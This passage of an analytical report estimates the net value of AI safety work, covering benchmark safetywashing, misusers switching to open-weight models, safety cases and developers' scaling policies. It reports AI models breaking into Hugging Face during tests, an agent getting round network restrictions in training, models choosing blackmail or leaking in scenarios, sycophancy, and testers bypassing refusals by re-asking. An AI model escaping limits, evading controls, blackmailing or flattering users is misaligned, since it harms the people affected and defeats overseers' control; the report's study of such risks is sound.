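A figure above 100% means that the model was safer on that test after the defence than before it. The 100% in the fourth row refers to a small rise, of less than one point. The frozen models scored at most 0.7 points below the originals on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

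The results suggest that X can be smaller if the developer looks for it. But freezing requires the developer to know which other risk has gone up, since the search for neurons starts from prompts for that risk. It can't protect against a side effect that nobody has thought to test for. Freezing is also untested on large commercial models, where the developer would have to protect against many risks at once.

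### From benchmark scores to catastrophe

A toxicity score is an average rating from a piece of software, a misuse score is a share of requests, and a privacy-agreement score comes from a correlation between the model's judgments and people's. None of these scores is a probability of harm. Meng and colleagues warn against comparing the levels of different scores, so they use changes relative to the starting point. But a 30% rise in toxicity and a 30% fall in privacy leakage don't cancel out either, because adding them requires a weight for each score, which the study doesn't provide.

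Suppose a privacy defence on Llama-3.2-1B lowers a privacy score by 20 points. This figure and the weights below are invented, but the changes in the other scores are those measured for NPO. A consumer regulator cares about everyday harm and weights each score in complaints per point. An analyst who counts only microdooms gives weight to misuse, because it could lead to a catastrophe, and a little to privacy, because stolen personal data could help an attacker.

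| Score | Change in points | Regulator's weight | Complaints avoided | Analyst's weight | Microdooms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −20 | 3 | 60 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Misuse | +13 | 1 | −13 | 0.5 | −6.5 |
| Bias query | +13 | 1 | −13 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias agreement | −17 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Net | | | 51 | | −5.5 |

For the regulator, the gross effect is 60 and the net effect is 51, so the offset ratio is 0.15. For the analyst, the gross effect is 1 and the net effect is −5.5, so the ratio is 6.5. The ratios differ only because the regulator and the analyst weight the same measurements differently.

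A single weight per point is also too simple. If a misuser can ask five times and each answer is independent, raising the misuse score from 0.37 to 0.50 raises the chance of at least one useful reply from 90% to 97%, an increase of 7 points rather than 13. The weight also depends on the model's capabilities. A model with one billion parameters may comply with a request for help with a weapon but be unable to give any, in which case the weight on its misuse score should be about zero. The same 13 points could matter a great deal on a model with extensive knowledge of biology. An analyst would therefore need a separate weight for each score on each model, based on a threat model, since no benchmark provides these weights.

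For catastrophic risk, the study is therefore best read as evidence about how often side effects occur and how badly weak tests miss them, and it gives no usable value for X.

### Other evidence that training against one problem affects another

Few studies deliberately train against one kind of misbehaviour and measure another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, a 2026 paper, reports that safety training can make a model's harmful behaviour under reinforcement learning either more or less likely, depending on the design of the training environment. This is consistent with the CrossRiskEval results, which also go in both directions.

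*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 model versions from five families, saved at successive stages of training. It measured sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Every base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, already tended to give way to a claim in the prompt. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects in conversation was largely absent from the base models but present in every model that had been trained further.

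That further training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and developers use it to make models both safer and more useful. It therefore seems to bring a fault along with its benefits. This evidence has two weaknesses. Base models aren't built for conversation, so they may lack the fault partly because they lack the setting in which it occurs. The training also serves commercial purposes, so only part of the fault should be attributed to safety work.

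### The safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave an early and influential account of side effects on capabilities in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Work that raises a model's score on a safety test may also raise its general abilities, which is called a capability externality. They regard such a gain in abilities as mixed for safety, because a more intelligent model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage.

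They proposed that safety researchers should aim to improve the balance between the two, or "so to speak, improve a safety-capabilities ratio". In practice, the researcher measures how much a method improves the safety score and how much it improves ordinary abilities, such as accuracy at recognising images or reward in video games. The most cautious researchers would choose methods that leave those abilities almost unchanged.

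Their example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models detect anomalies better without any special effort, so a method that makes a model more accurate will look like safety progress even though the model is no safer than expected for its accuracy. Other methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and only these improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

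The argument separates a gain from what would have happened by default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new training method raises a safety score from 60 to 70 and a capability score from 50 to 54. If each extra point of capability usually brings 1.5 points on the safety test, the capability gain explains 6 of the 10 safety points, and only 4 are specific to safety. Ordinary progress would have produced the other 6 sooner or later, so an analyst should count them as deadweight in c. The 4-point capability gain goes into X.

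A literal ratio would be a poor guide because it depends on where the capability scale starts. In the example, the ratio rises from 60/50 = 1.2 to 70/54 = 1.3. If the same researcher measured capability by a chess-style rating that went from 1,000 to 1,200, the ratio would fall, because the rating would rise by 20% and the numerator by only 17%. But the zero of such a rating is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 to every rating would make the ratio rise instead of fall, though nothing real had changed. Reporting the two changes separately is safer, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

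Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many neglected problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field would advance capabilities anyway. Their second point assumes a high c for capability work, which would also mean that a safety researcher's advance does little harm.

Another objection was that safety work causes risk compensation, in which a false sense of security leads companies to release models earlier. The reply in 2022 was that many companies had no credible safety effort to reassure them, though the field should watch for the problem later. Trammell expressed a similar view in 2024, that companies were not yet holding back much.

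Researchers still usually check whether a safety method reduces a model's capabilities, but not whether it increases them. *SEDATE* (2026), a method for making language models less aggressive in several languages, used five tests of ordinary ability, such as reading comprehension and school mathematics, to check that it hadn't damaged the models. Such damage matters because developers won't adopt a defence that makes a product worse. Researchers have less reason to worry if the scores go up.

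The same tests can still reveal externalities when authors publish the figures. Meng and colleagues measured MMLU for all 18 models they defended. Sixteen scored lower than the originals, and two scored higher by less than 0.1 points each. Scores fell by about 0.7 points on average and by 2.4 at most. By this measure, the six defences had no capability externality, but MMLU would miss other gains, such as better instruction-following that makes a model sell better.

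### Which safety benchmarks measure capability

A safety score can also mislead when a developer compares different models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far common safety benchmarks simply rank models by general ability. Safetywashing means presenting a capability advance as progress on safety, for example by training a larger model and citing its better score on a safety test.

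The method combines chat models' scores on a dozen capability tests in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge into one number per model. This number is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, and it captured 71% of that variation. The method then ranks the models by this number and by their score on each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher means safer, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model always scores as safer, and −100% means that it always scores as less safe.

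| What the benchmark covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Long-text and graduate-level questions for research on overseeing stronger AI | QuALITY 89%, GPQA 78% |
| Everyday moral knowledge | ETHICS 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 81% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench 79%, Chatbot Arena 62% |
| Older tests with misleading text | ANLI 82%, AdvGLUE 66%, AdvGLUE++ 46% |
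| Bias | BBQ (clear context) 77%, Discrim-Eval 33%, CrowS-Pairs 29%, BBQ (ambiguous context) −37% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Brier score 96%, calibration error 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding harm in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI −50% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP −81% to −88% |

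For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

This happens because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the calibration error (the squared gap between confidence and accuracy) plus a × (1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims 99% is overconfident, yet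 scores 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. The second model scores better because it is more accurate, although it is worse calibrated.

Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers report how strongly each new benchmark correlates with capability, design benchmarks that aren't tied to capability, and avoid problems that larger models will probably solve. In an impact estimate, a project that raises TruthfulQA scores has a high c, since the next generation of models would have scored higher anyway.

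### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation across models doesn't measure the capability externality of a project. A method might raise a model's score on TruthfulQA without making the model more capable, and so add nothing to X. Measuring the externality requires testing the same model before and after the method is applied. Ren and colleagues knew this, but argued that researchers tend to stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because scaling up is the easiest way to raise the score.

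The study also treats positive and negative correlations differently. The test of weapons-related knowledge in biology is as closely tied to capability as QuALITY is, with a correlation of −88%, but it counts as resistant to safetywashing because a company can't improve its score by making the model bigger. This makes sense for the study's purpose, but the negative correlation still matters for an estimate. If safety work makes models more capable, by default it also gives them more knowledge that could help an attacker, and the sycophancy tests suggest that it makes them more inclined to flatter users.

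With only 26 chat models, the correlations near zero are very imprecise. If a benchmark had no connection with capability, its correlation would still fall anywhere between about −39% and 39% by chance in 19 cases out of 20. So the study can't establish whether jailbreak resistance falls as models improve.

Later work shows that small samples can be misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran benchmarks for AI agents, meaning models that take actions with tools. One benchmark asks the model to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, and another tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Across seven models, those better at recognising harmless records as harmless were more likely to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the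 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An analyst who relied on the first seven models would have added an offset to their estimate that the larger sample doesn't support.

The choice of score can also create or remove a correlation with capability. On the same recognition test, Wang and colleagues found a correlation with MMLU of +0.76 with the official score, and +0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised harmless records. The official score is also flawed because a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

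Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did a larger comparison of this kind, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks that claim to measure the same safety property often correlated only weakly with each other. This may be because some of the benchmarks don't work, or because people mean different things by words like "bias". BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning more closely than other tests of bias, which agrees with the 2024 result. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

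*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* also re-examines the 2024 data. Its appendix shows that most of the benchmarks with low capability correlations are only weakly correlated with one another, apart from the three jailbreak tests. If so, a gain on one of them is weak evidence about the others, and an analyst who wants to know X has to test each risk separately.

The link between capability and safety may also depend on which behaviour a benchmark tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities when given the chance, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models in fictional scenarios and found that the more knowledgeable ones were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge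 and good behaviour. Either number would be hard to build an estimate on, but neither gives any reason to think that more capable models will behave better on their own.

### Turning a capability gain into added risk

Even an exact measure of the capability gain would not be a measure of risk. Suppose a safety method raises the best model's score on a broad capability index by 0.5 points, and the field normally gains 15 points a year. The method is then worth about 12 days of progress. If an analyst believes that each month by which dangerous AI arrives earlier adds 30 microdooms, X is 12 microdooms. (All these figures are invented.)

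The 12-day speedup may not last. If another laboratory would have found the same method within a year, the field is ahead of schedule only for that year, and dangerous AI arrives earlier only if it was due during that time. A method that every company uses for a decade has a much larger effect, especially if later methods build on it. This is partly why people still disagree about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known case, has sped up AI.

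## Observation: what misusers and developers did when safeguards changed

To estimate b, an analyst has to look at what misusers and developers do when safeguards change. There is much more evidence from 2025 and 2026 about how good misusers' alternatives are than about how many misusers switch to them.

### Misusers who switch to another model

Suppose a filter blocks a group of misusers. Some give up, and the rest turn to a different model that may help them less. The harm that the filter still avoids is

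harm avoided = gross effect × (1 − s × q)

where s is the share of blocked misusers who switch and q is how useful their substitute is relative to the blocked model. In the net-effect formula, s × q is the part of b that comes from switching. If 60% switch and the substitute is 80% as useful, 52% of the gross effect remains, so a filter with a gross effect of 100 microdooms is worth 52. If 90% switch and the substitute is 95% as useful, the same filter is worth only 14.5.

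An analyst has to measure q relative to what the misuser could do without any AI. Suppose textbooks alone give a 5% chance of success, the blocked model 10% and the substitute 8%. The blocked model adds 5 percentage points and the substitute adds 3, so q is 3/5, or 0.6, rather than 8/10.

The formula also needs averages weighted by harm, because the misusers who would do the most harm are probably also the best at getting round a filter. Suppose half of the blocked misusers are novices with s = 0.3 and q = 0.5, and half belong to organised groups with s = 0.9 and q = 0.95. Averaging over people gives s = 0.6 and q of about 0.73, so 57% of the gross effect seems to remain. But if the organised groups account for 90% of the harm, only about 22% remains.

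Switching can make the filter harmful only if q is above 1, which is possible. A misuser who runs a model on a private computer no longer risks a ban or a report to the police. If that makes the substitute 20% more useful to a careful criminal (q = 1.2), and 90% switch (s = 0.9), s × q is 1.08 and the filter slightly raises the risk.

### How far open-weight models lag

The obvious substitute is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and anyone with the parameters can often reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore the main public evidence on q.

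Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far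 as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

AISI warns that the narrowing may not continue, because two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and open-weight models had yet to match them. Later results suggest that its caution was justified. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, which beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months.

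The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* argues, based on private tests, that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap. The people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

Converting a lag in months into a value of q requires knowing the harm in question, because usefulness depends on it. If an attack needs an ability that only the newest closed models have, q is close to zero until an open-weight model has it too, and close to 1 afterwards. In that extreme case, if 90% of blocked misusers switch as soon as they can, the share of the gross effect that remains depends on the lag and on the period the estimate covers.

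| Lag of open-weight models | Gross effect left over one year | Gross effect left over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 25% |
| 7 months | 63% | 36% |
| 10 months | 85% | 48% |

If older open-weight models already give some help, all of these shares are too high. If the true lag is eight months rather than four, the one-year figure rises from 40% to 70%.

The table also leaves out what defenders do during the lag. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. A safeguard that holds attackers off for five months could then reduce harm permanently, because the open-weight model would be less useful to attackers when it arrives. That would lower q, but only if defenders use the time.

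### How many misusers switch

There is much less evidence on substitution. Developers publish reports on accounts they have caught and banned, but they can't see what a misuser does after the ban. Government institutes test models but don't track the people who misuse them. Open-weight models run on private systems where nobody can monitor them, so even a large move to such models after a company tightens its safeguards could go unnoticed.

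Indirect evidence suggests that little stops a determined misuser from switching. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model in AISI's tests, occasionally refused a cyber task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of the attack work. Price is no obstacle either, since at advertised prices a full run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, the older of the two Opus models, but DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

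Misusers may not know which model suits them or may lack the skill to set one up, and some only misuse whichever chatbot they already have. An analyst probably has to try values of s from about 0.3 to 0.95. With lags of 4 to 7 months and the same pattern for q, 37% to 88% of the gross effect remains over one year, and 21% to 79% over two. Both ranges are wide, but the lag keeps them well above zero.

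### Safety cases without a term for switching

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could build a quantitative one. The developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards, records how long the team needs to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and converts that time into an estimate of risk.

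The conversion starts from the yearly risk, which is the number of attempts a, times the damage per success D, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance grows with the time a misuser spends. If evading safeguards takes an extra time E, the misuser has the same chance of success at time t + E as they would have had at time t with an unprotected assistant. The result of the conversion, called uplift, is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk if the developer had not deployed it.

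In this invented example, there are five attempts a year, each lasting 20 weeks, and each success kills 1,000 people. Evading the safeguards takes 8 of the 20 weeks. The last row adds an open-weight model that has no working safeguards and is slightly weaker than the assistant.

| What misusers can use | Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 50 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 500 |
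| Assistant with safeguards | 4% | 200 |
| Assistant with safeguards, or the open-weight model | 8% | 400 |

Without the open-weight model, the safeguards prevent 300 deaths a year. With it, misusers skip the assistant and the safeguards prevent only 100, an offset ratio of about 0.67. Making the assistant twice as hard to jailbreak would lower the developer's own estimate further but save no one, because the misusers have already stopped using the assistant.

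The model from Clymer and colleagues has no separate term for this. It fixes the number of attempts per year and assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Other AI models appear only as a tool that the red team may use. This is reasonable for their purpose of bounding the risk from one assistant, but an analyst can't use the result to determine the safeguards' net effect.

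Whether an assistant stays within a developer's risk limit can also depend on what the world with "no assistant deployed" is assumed to contain. Suppose the limit is 120 extra deaths a year. Compared with a world without AI, the safeguarded assistant adds 150 deaths and exceeds the limit. Compared with a world that has the open-weight model, where 400 people die anyway, the safeguarded assistant adds none, and the assistant with no safeguards adds only 100 and stays within the limit.

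Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responds within one month acts in time. If another developer releases the weights of a comparable model, the effect on misusers is the same as that of the jailbreak, but the first developer can't respond by restricting access to that model.

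They exclude measures that make society more robust, but note that their model could include them as a lower D or a lower chance of success. Switching to another AI model doesn't offset such measures. Better-protected power stations, for example, are harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses.

### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a world where other developers' models already exist. Its absolute risk is the total risk it poses. For one release viewed alone, marginal risk is the right quantity, for the same reason that an estimate of what safety work achieves should subtract work that others would have done anyway.

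The argument that a missing safeguard adds no marginal risk goes wrong when several developers use it. Suppose two companies have equally good models, misusers move freely between them, and unrestricted access to either model causes 100 units of harm. If neither company has a safeguard, adding one at a single company achieves nothing, so each can say that its own lack of safeguards adds no marginal risk. If both have safeguards, removing either company's brings back all 100 units. If safeguards cost money, both situations can be equilibria, because a company gains nothing by being the first to add a safeguard, and neither wants to be responsible for the 100 units by being the first to remove one.

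Impact estimates have the same problem. If both safeguards are in place and each is credited with the harm that would return without it, the credits add up to 200 units, twice the harm there was to prevent. If only one is in place, it gets no credit, even though it is half of what would prevent the harm. An analyst has to value the two together, or estimate how much one company's safeguard raises the chance that the other company adopts one.

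### Company rules that depend on competitors

The large developers have written marginal risk into their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. Models at either level need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical ones also need them during development. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first confirm the release and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

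The condition about overall risk requires an estimate of the net effect, though the framework doesn't say how to make one. The promise to stay more protective limits the damage. If every developer followed that rule, none could go below another and the clause would never lower any safeguards. The clause matters because some developers don't follow the rule, and their safeguards could then set the minimum for OpenAI's.

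Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of capability to required protections and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stated reason is a collective action problem, in which developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on. Anthropic says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

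*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the policy's rewrite, notes that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise its commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones. So the old promise was weaker than it looked. When marginal risk is a major part of a decision to go ahead, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish what it knows about competitors' protections and get approval from its board and its oversight trust.

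An appendix makes some commitments depend on what competitors do. "Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of past AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong protections | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
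| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Under these rules, b can have either sign. If research helps every leading company protect its models, Anthropic's commitment becomes stricter (second row), so its response adds to the gain. If a competitor catches up without protections, Anthropic's commitment to delay lapses. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, so the policy sets a minimum. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, still includes the appendix.

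### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

The best-documented change in developers' behaviour followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under evaluation. OpenAI disclosed that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that for the test it had made them less likely to refuse cyber requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after the disclosure, Anthropic said its models had also breached real systems during tests.

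OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what the company changed by 18 August. It stopped its best models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored these uses one at a time. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. A significant number of projects with its next model, Astra, stayed paused until they met stricter security rules.

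OpenAI also spent more on safety, as the thermostat argument predicts developers will do in response to visible incidents. It now monitors every training run and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated investigators examine suspicious activity, and staff should pause it if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

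OpenAI's restraint was real, but part of it was short-lived. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run got round network restrictions on 20 September, and that OpenAI then paused other training and testing with tools for its most capable models. The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

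### Releases that came with safeguards

On 7 August, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 3 September it began releasing the model. It limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic also divided access in September 2026, when it released one model in two versions with different safeguards.

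Restricting features lets a developer offer most of a model's usefulness while withholding the part that causes most concern. If OpenAI had lacked reliable ways to restrict the cyber features, its framework would have barred the release, unless the company used the clause about competitors. This looks like risk compensation, but whether the safeguards lowered risk depends on what the company would have done without them.

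Let R be the risk from releasing the model with no safeguards, r the share of that risk that remains with safeguards, and p the chance that the company would have released it anyway. Without the safeguards the expected risk is p × R, and with them it is r × R, so

net effect = R × (p − r)

Suppose R is 60 microdooms and the safeguards remove 80% of the risk, so r = 0.2. The gross effect is 48 microdooms.

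| Chance that the company would have released anyway (p) | Net effect (microdooms) | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −12 | 1.25 |

The safeguards reduce risk whenever p, the chance that the company would have released the model without them, is larger than r, the share of the risk that remains with them. A safeguard that removes 80% of the risk breaks even if that chance was 20%, and one that removes 95% breaks even if it was 5%.

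Oddly, the more firmly a company promises not to release an unsafe model, the lower p is, and the worse any imperfect safeguard looks. A clause that lets the company follow less careful competitors raises p and makes the same safeguard look better. In both cases the promise changes the offset, and the promise itself deserves credit for the risk it prevents.

The table counts only risk from the release. It leaves out the model's benefits, including its use by defenders. It also treats an unreleased model as harmless, and the Hugging Face incident shows that this is wrong. Risks inside the company cancel out of the comparison if the company would use the model internally either way. For the same reason, safeguards on internal use, such as monitoring, probably have a high p and a small offset. But p is below 1 there too, because OpenAI paused some internal work until it had better controls.

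### Why the cases do not give an elasticity

The pauses and the shelved model show that by 2026 at least one leading developer was holding back at times, as Trammell's result requires. They don't show how much less it would hold back for a given improvement in safety.

Estimating an elasticity requires a change in the resources that safety takes and data on how much capability and safety the developer then chooses. The closest published measure of those resources is the overhead of monitoring, about 20%. At that overhead, 120 units of computing power cover 100 units of model use and 20 of monitoring. If researchers halved the overhead, the same 120 units would cover about 109 units of model use and 11 of monitoring. But a company could instead keep model use at 100 units and monitor twice as thoroughly. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show which it tends to do.

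OpenAI gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra's abilities as reasons for the changes, so nobody can separate its responses to the two. Both were bad news about safety, and developers may respond to good news at a different speed. They may slow down quickly after a public embarrassment and speed up only slowly after a quiet research success, or the reverse.

Companies also report their own reasons for a pause. OpenAI had a motive to describe its delay as caution, and bad publicity or possible regulation could have produced the same pause. Close competitors, on the other hand, may lead a company to end a pause before its safeguards are as good as it would like. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of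 OpenAI".

The length of the delays roughly caps one kind of offset. If safety research had been good enough to avoid the two-week training pause, OpenAI would have gained at most two weeks. Using the invented figure of 30 microdooms per month that dangerous AI arrives earlier, that comes to about 14 microdooms. The cap doesn't apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which has no announced release date. Alignment work that taught the model to stay within its limits most of the time might lead OpenAI to release it, and the value of that work would then depend on the failures that remain.

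## Published estimates of the value of AI safety work

People choosing a career or a grant can't wait for good data on b, the share of the gross effect that responses cancel, or X, the risk that the work adds elsewhere, and several have published estimates without such data. Most of these estimates value careers and training programmes rather than single safeguards. They work out the gross effect G in some detail and sometimes allow for c, the share of the work that others would have done anyway, but they almost never include b or X.

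### One more worker in a field of 350

One informal estimate asks how much existential risk an extra AI safety worker removes. It assumes that 350 people work in the field, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that going from nobody to 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of the workforce removes about the same amount of risk. This curve reproduces the published result:

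risk removed by n people = 20 points × ln(n + 1) / ln(100,001)

The first 350 people remove 10.18 points between them, and the next person removes another 0.0049 points, or 49 microdooms.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. If all 20 points come from growing the field from 350 people to 100,000, the next person is worth 101 microdooms. A September 2025 count found about 1,100 people in the field, and at that size the original curve gives 16 microdooms.

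The same estimate has two simpler versions. One spreads 10 percentage points of risk reduction evenly over the field's growth from 350 people to 10,000, which gives 10 microdooms per career. The other divides 10 percentage points very unequally among the existing 350 people, so the median person gets 31 microdooms and the average is 286. That average is credit for work already done, so it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would add. On the logarithmic curve, the average is 291 microdooms, about six times what the next person adds.

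All three versions set c, b and X to zero. They assume that each new worker adds one person to the field instead of taking a job that someone equally good would have filled, that no company relaxes because of the work, and that none of the work helps anyone build a more powerful model.

### A table for sceptics

A 2022 table of career estimates multiplies two probabilities, that AI causes a disaster by default and that alignment researchers prevent it, and divides the result by the number of researchers. With an invented 5% chance of disaster, a 10% chance of preventing it and 1,000 researchers, each researcher reduces the chance of disaster by 5 in a million, or 5 microdooms. The table's creator wanted to see how sceptical a person would have to be before the career stopped looking worthwhile, and concluded that the person would need to hold several confident beliefs at once.

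A commenter pointed out that this gives the average researcher's impact, which is higher than the impact of one additional researcher. The creator added a correction based on how much the field would lose if it were half the size. The commenter also suggested assuming that each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk by 5 to 10% of its current level, an idea also used in a later estimate.

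Another reader listed ways safety research could do harm. It could give decision-makers a false sense of safety, draw people into capability research, fix small problems that would have served as warnings, or spread dangerous information. That list covers b and both parts of X. The creator accepted the point in the text but did not change the formula, arguing that the harms would have to be very large to outweigh a reduction in extinction risk.

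This reply doesn't work, because the harms on the list also act through the probability of extinction. If the future is worth a trillion lives, removing a microdoom saves a million lives in expectation, and adding one loses just as many. Large stakes make the net effect matter more, but they don't make it more likely to be positive.

### Research years as the unit

The most detailed of these models is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). It estimates the value of events meant to interest machine-learning researchers in safety, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work by an average research scientist, at peak productivity, starting now, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models hard to fool. Work on more relevant topics gets a higher weight. A programme's benefit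 is the number of QARYs its participants produce with the programme, minus the number they would produce without it.

In the model's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers. Each has a 1% chance of moving from a topic with a weight of 0 to one with a weight of 1, and those who move stay there for 60 years. The expected gain is 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars.

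| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest to detect hidden "trojan" behaviour in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Social event at a large conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Paying a very able scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

Comparing outcomes with and without the programme accounts well for part of c. The model assumes that half of the entrants' research was already on trojans, so the average weight of their topics is 5.05 before the contest. The contest moves 2% of their research to trojans, which have a weight of 10, and the average rises to 5.15. A cruder estimate would have credited the contest with the full 5.15 instead of the 0.10 increase.

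The model also makes research worth 20% less for each year it is delayed. The Center for AI Safety justifies this partly by saying that early research in a small field changes more than later research in a crowded one, which is another way of allowing for c. But the model doesn't account for whether another donor would have paid the scientist, or whether an AI company would have done the same research itself.

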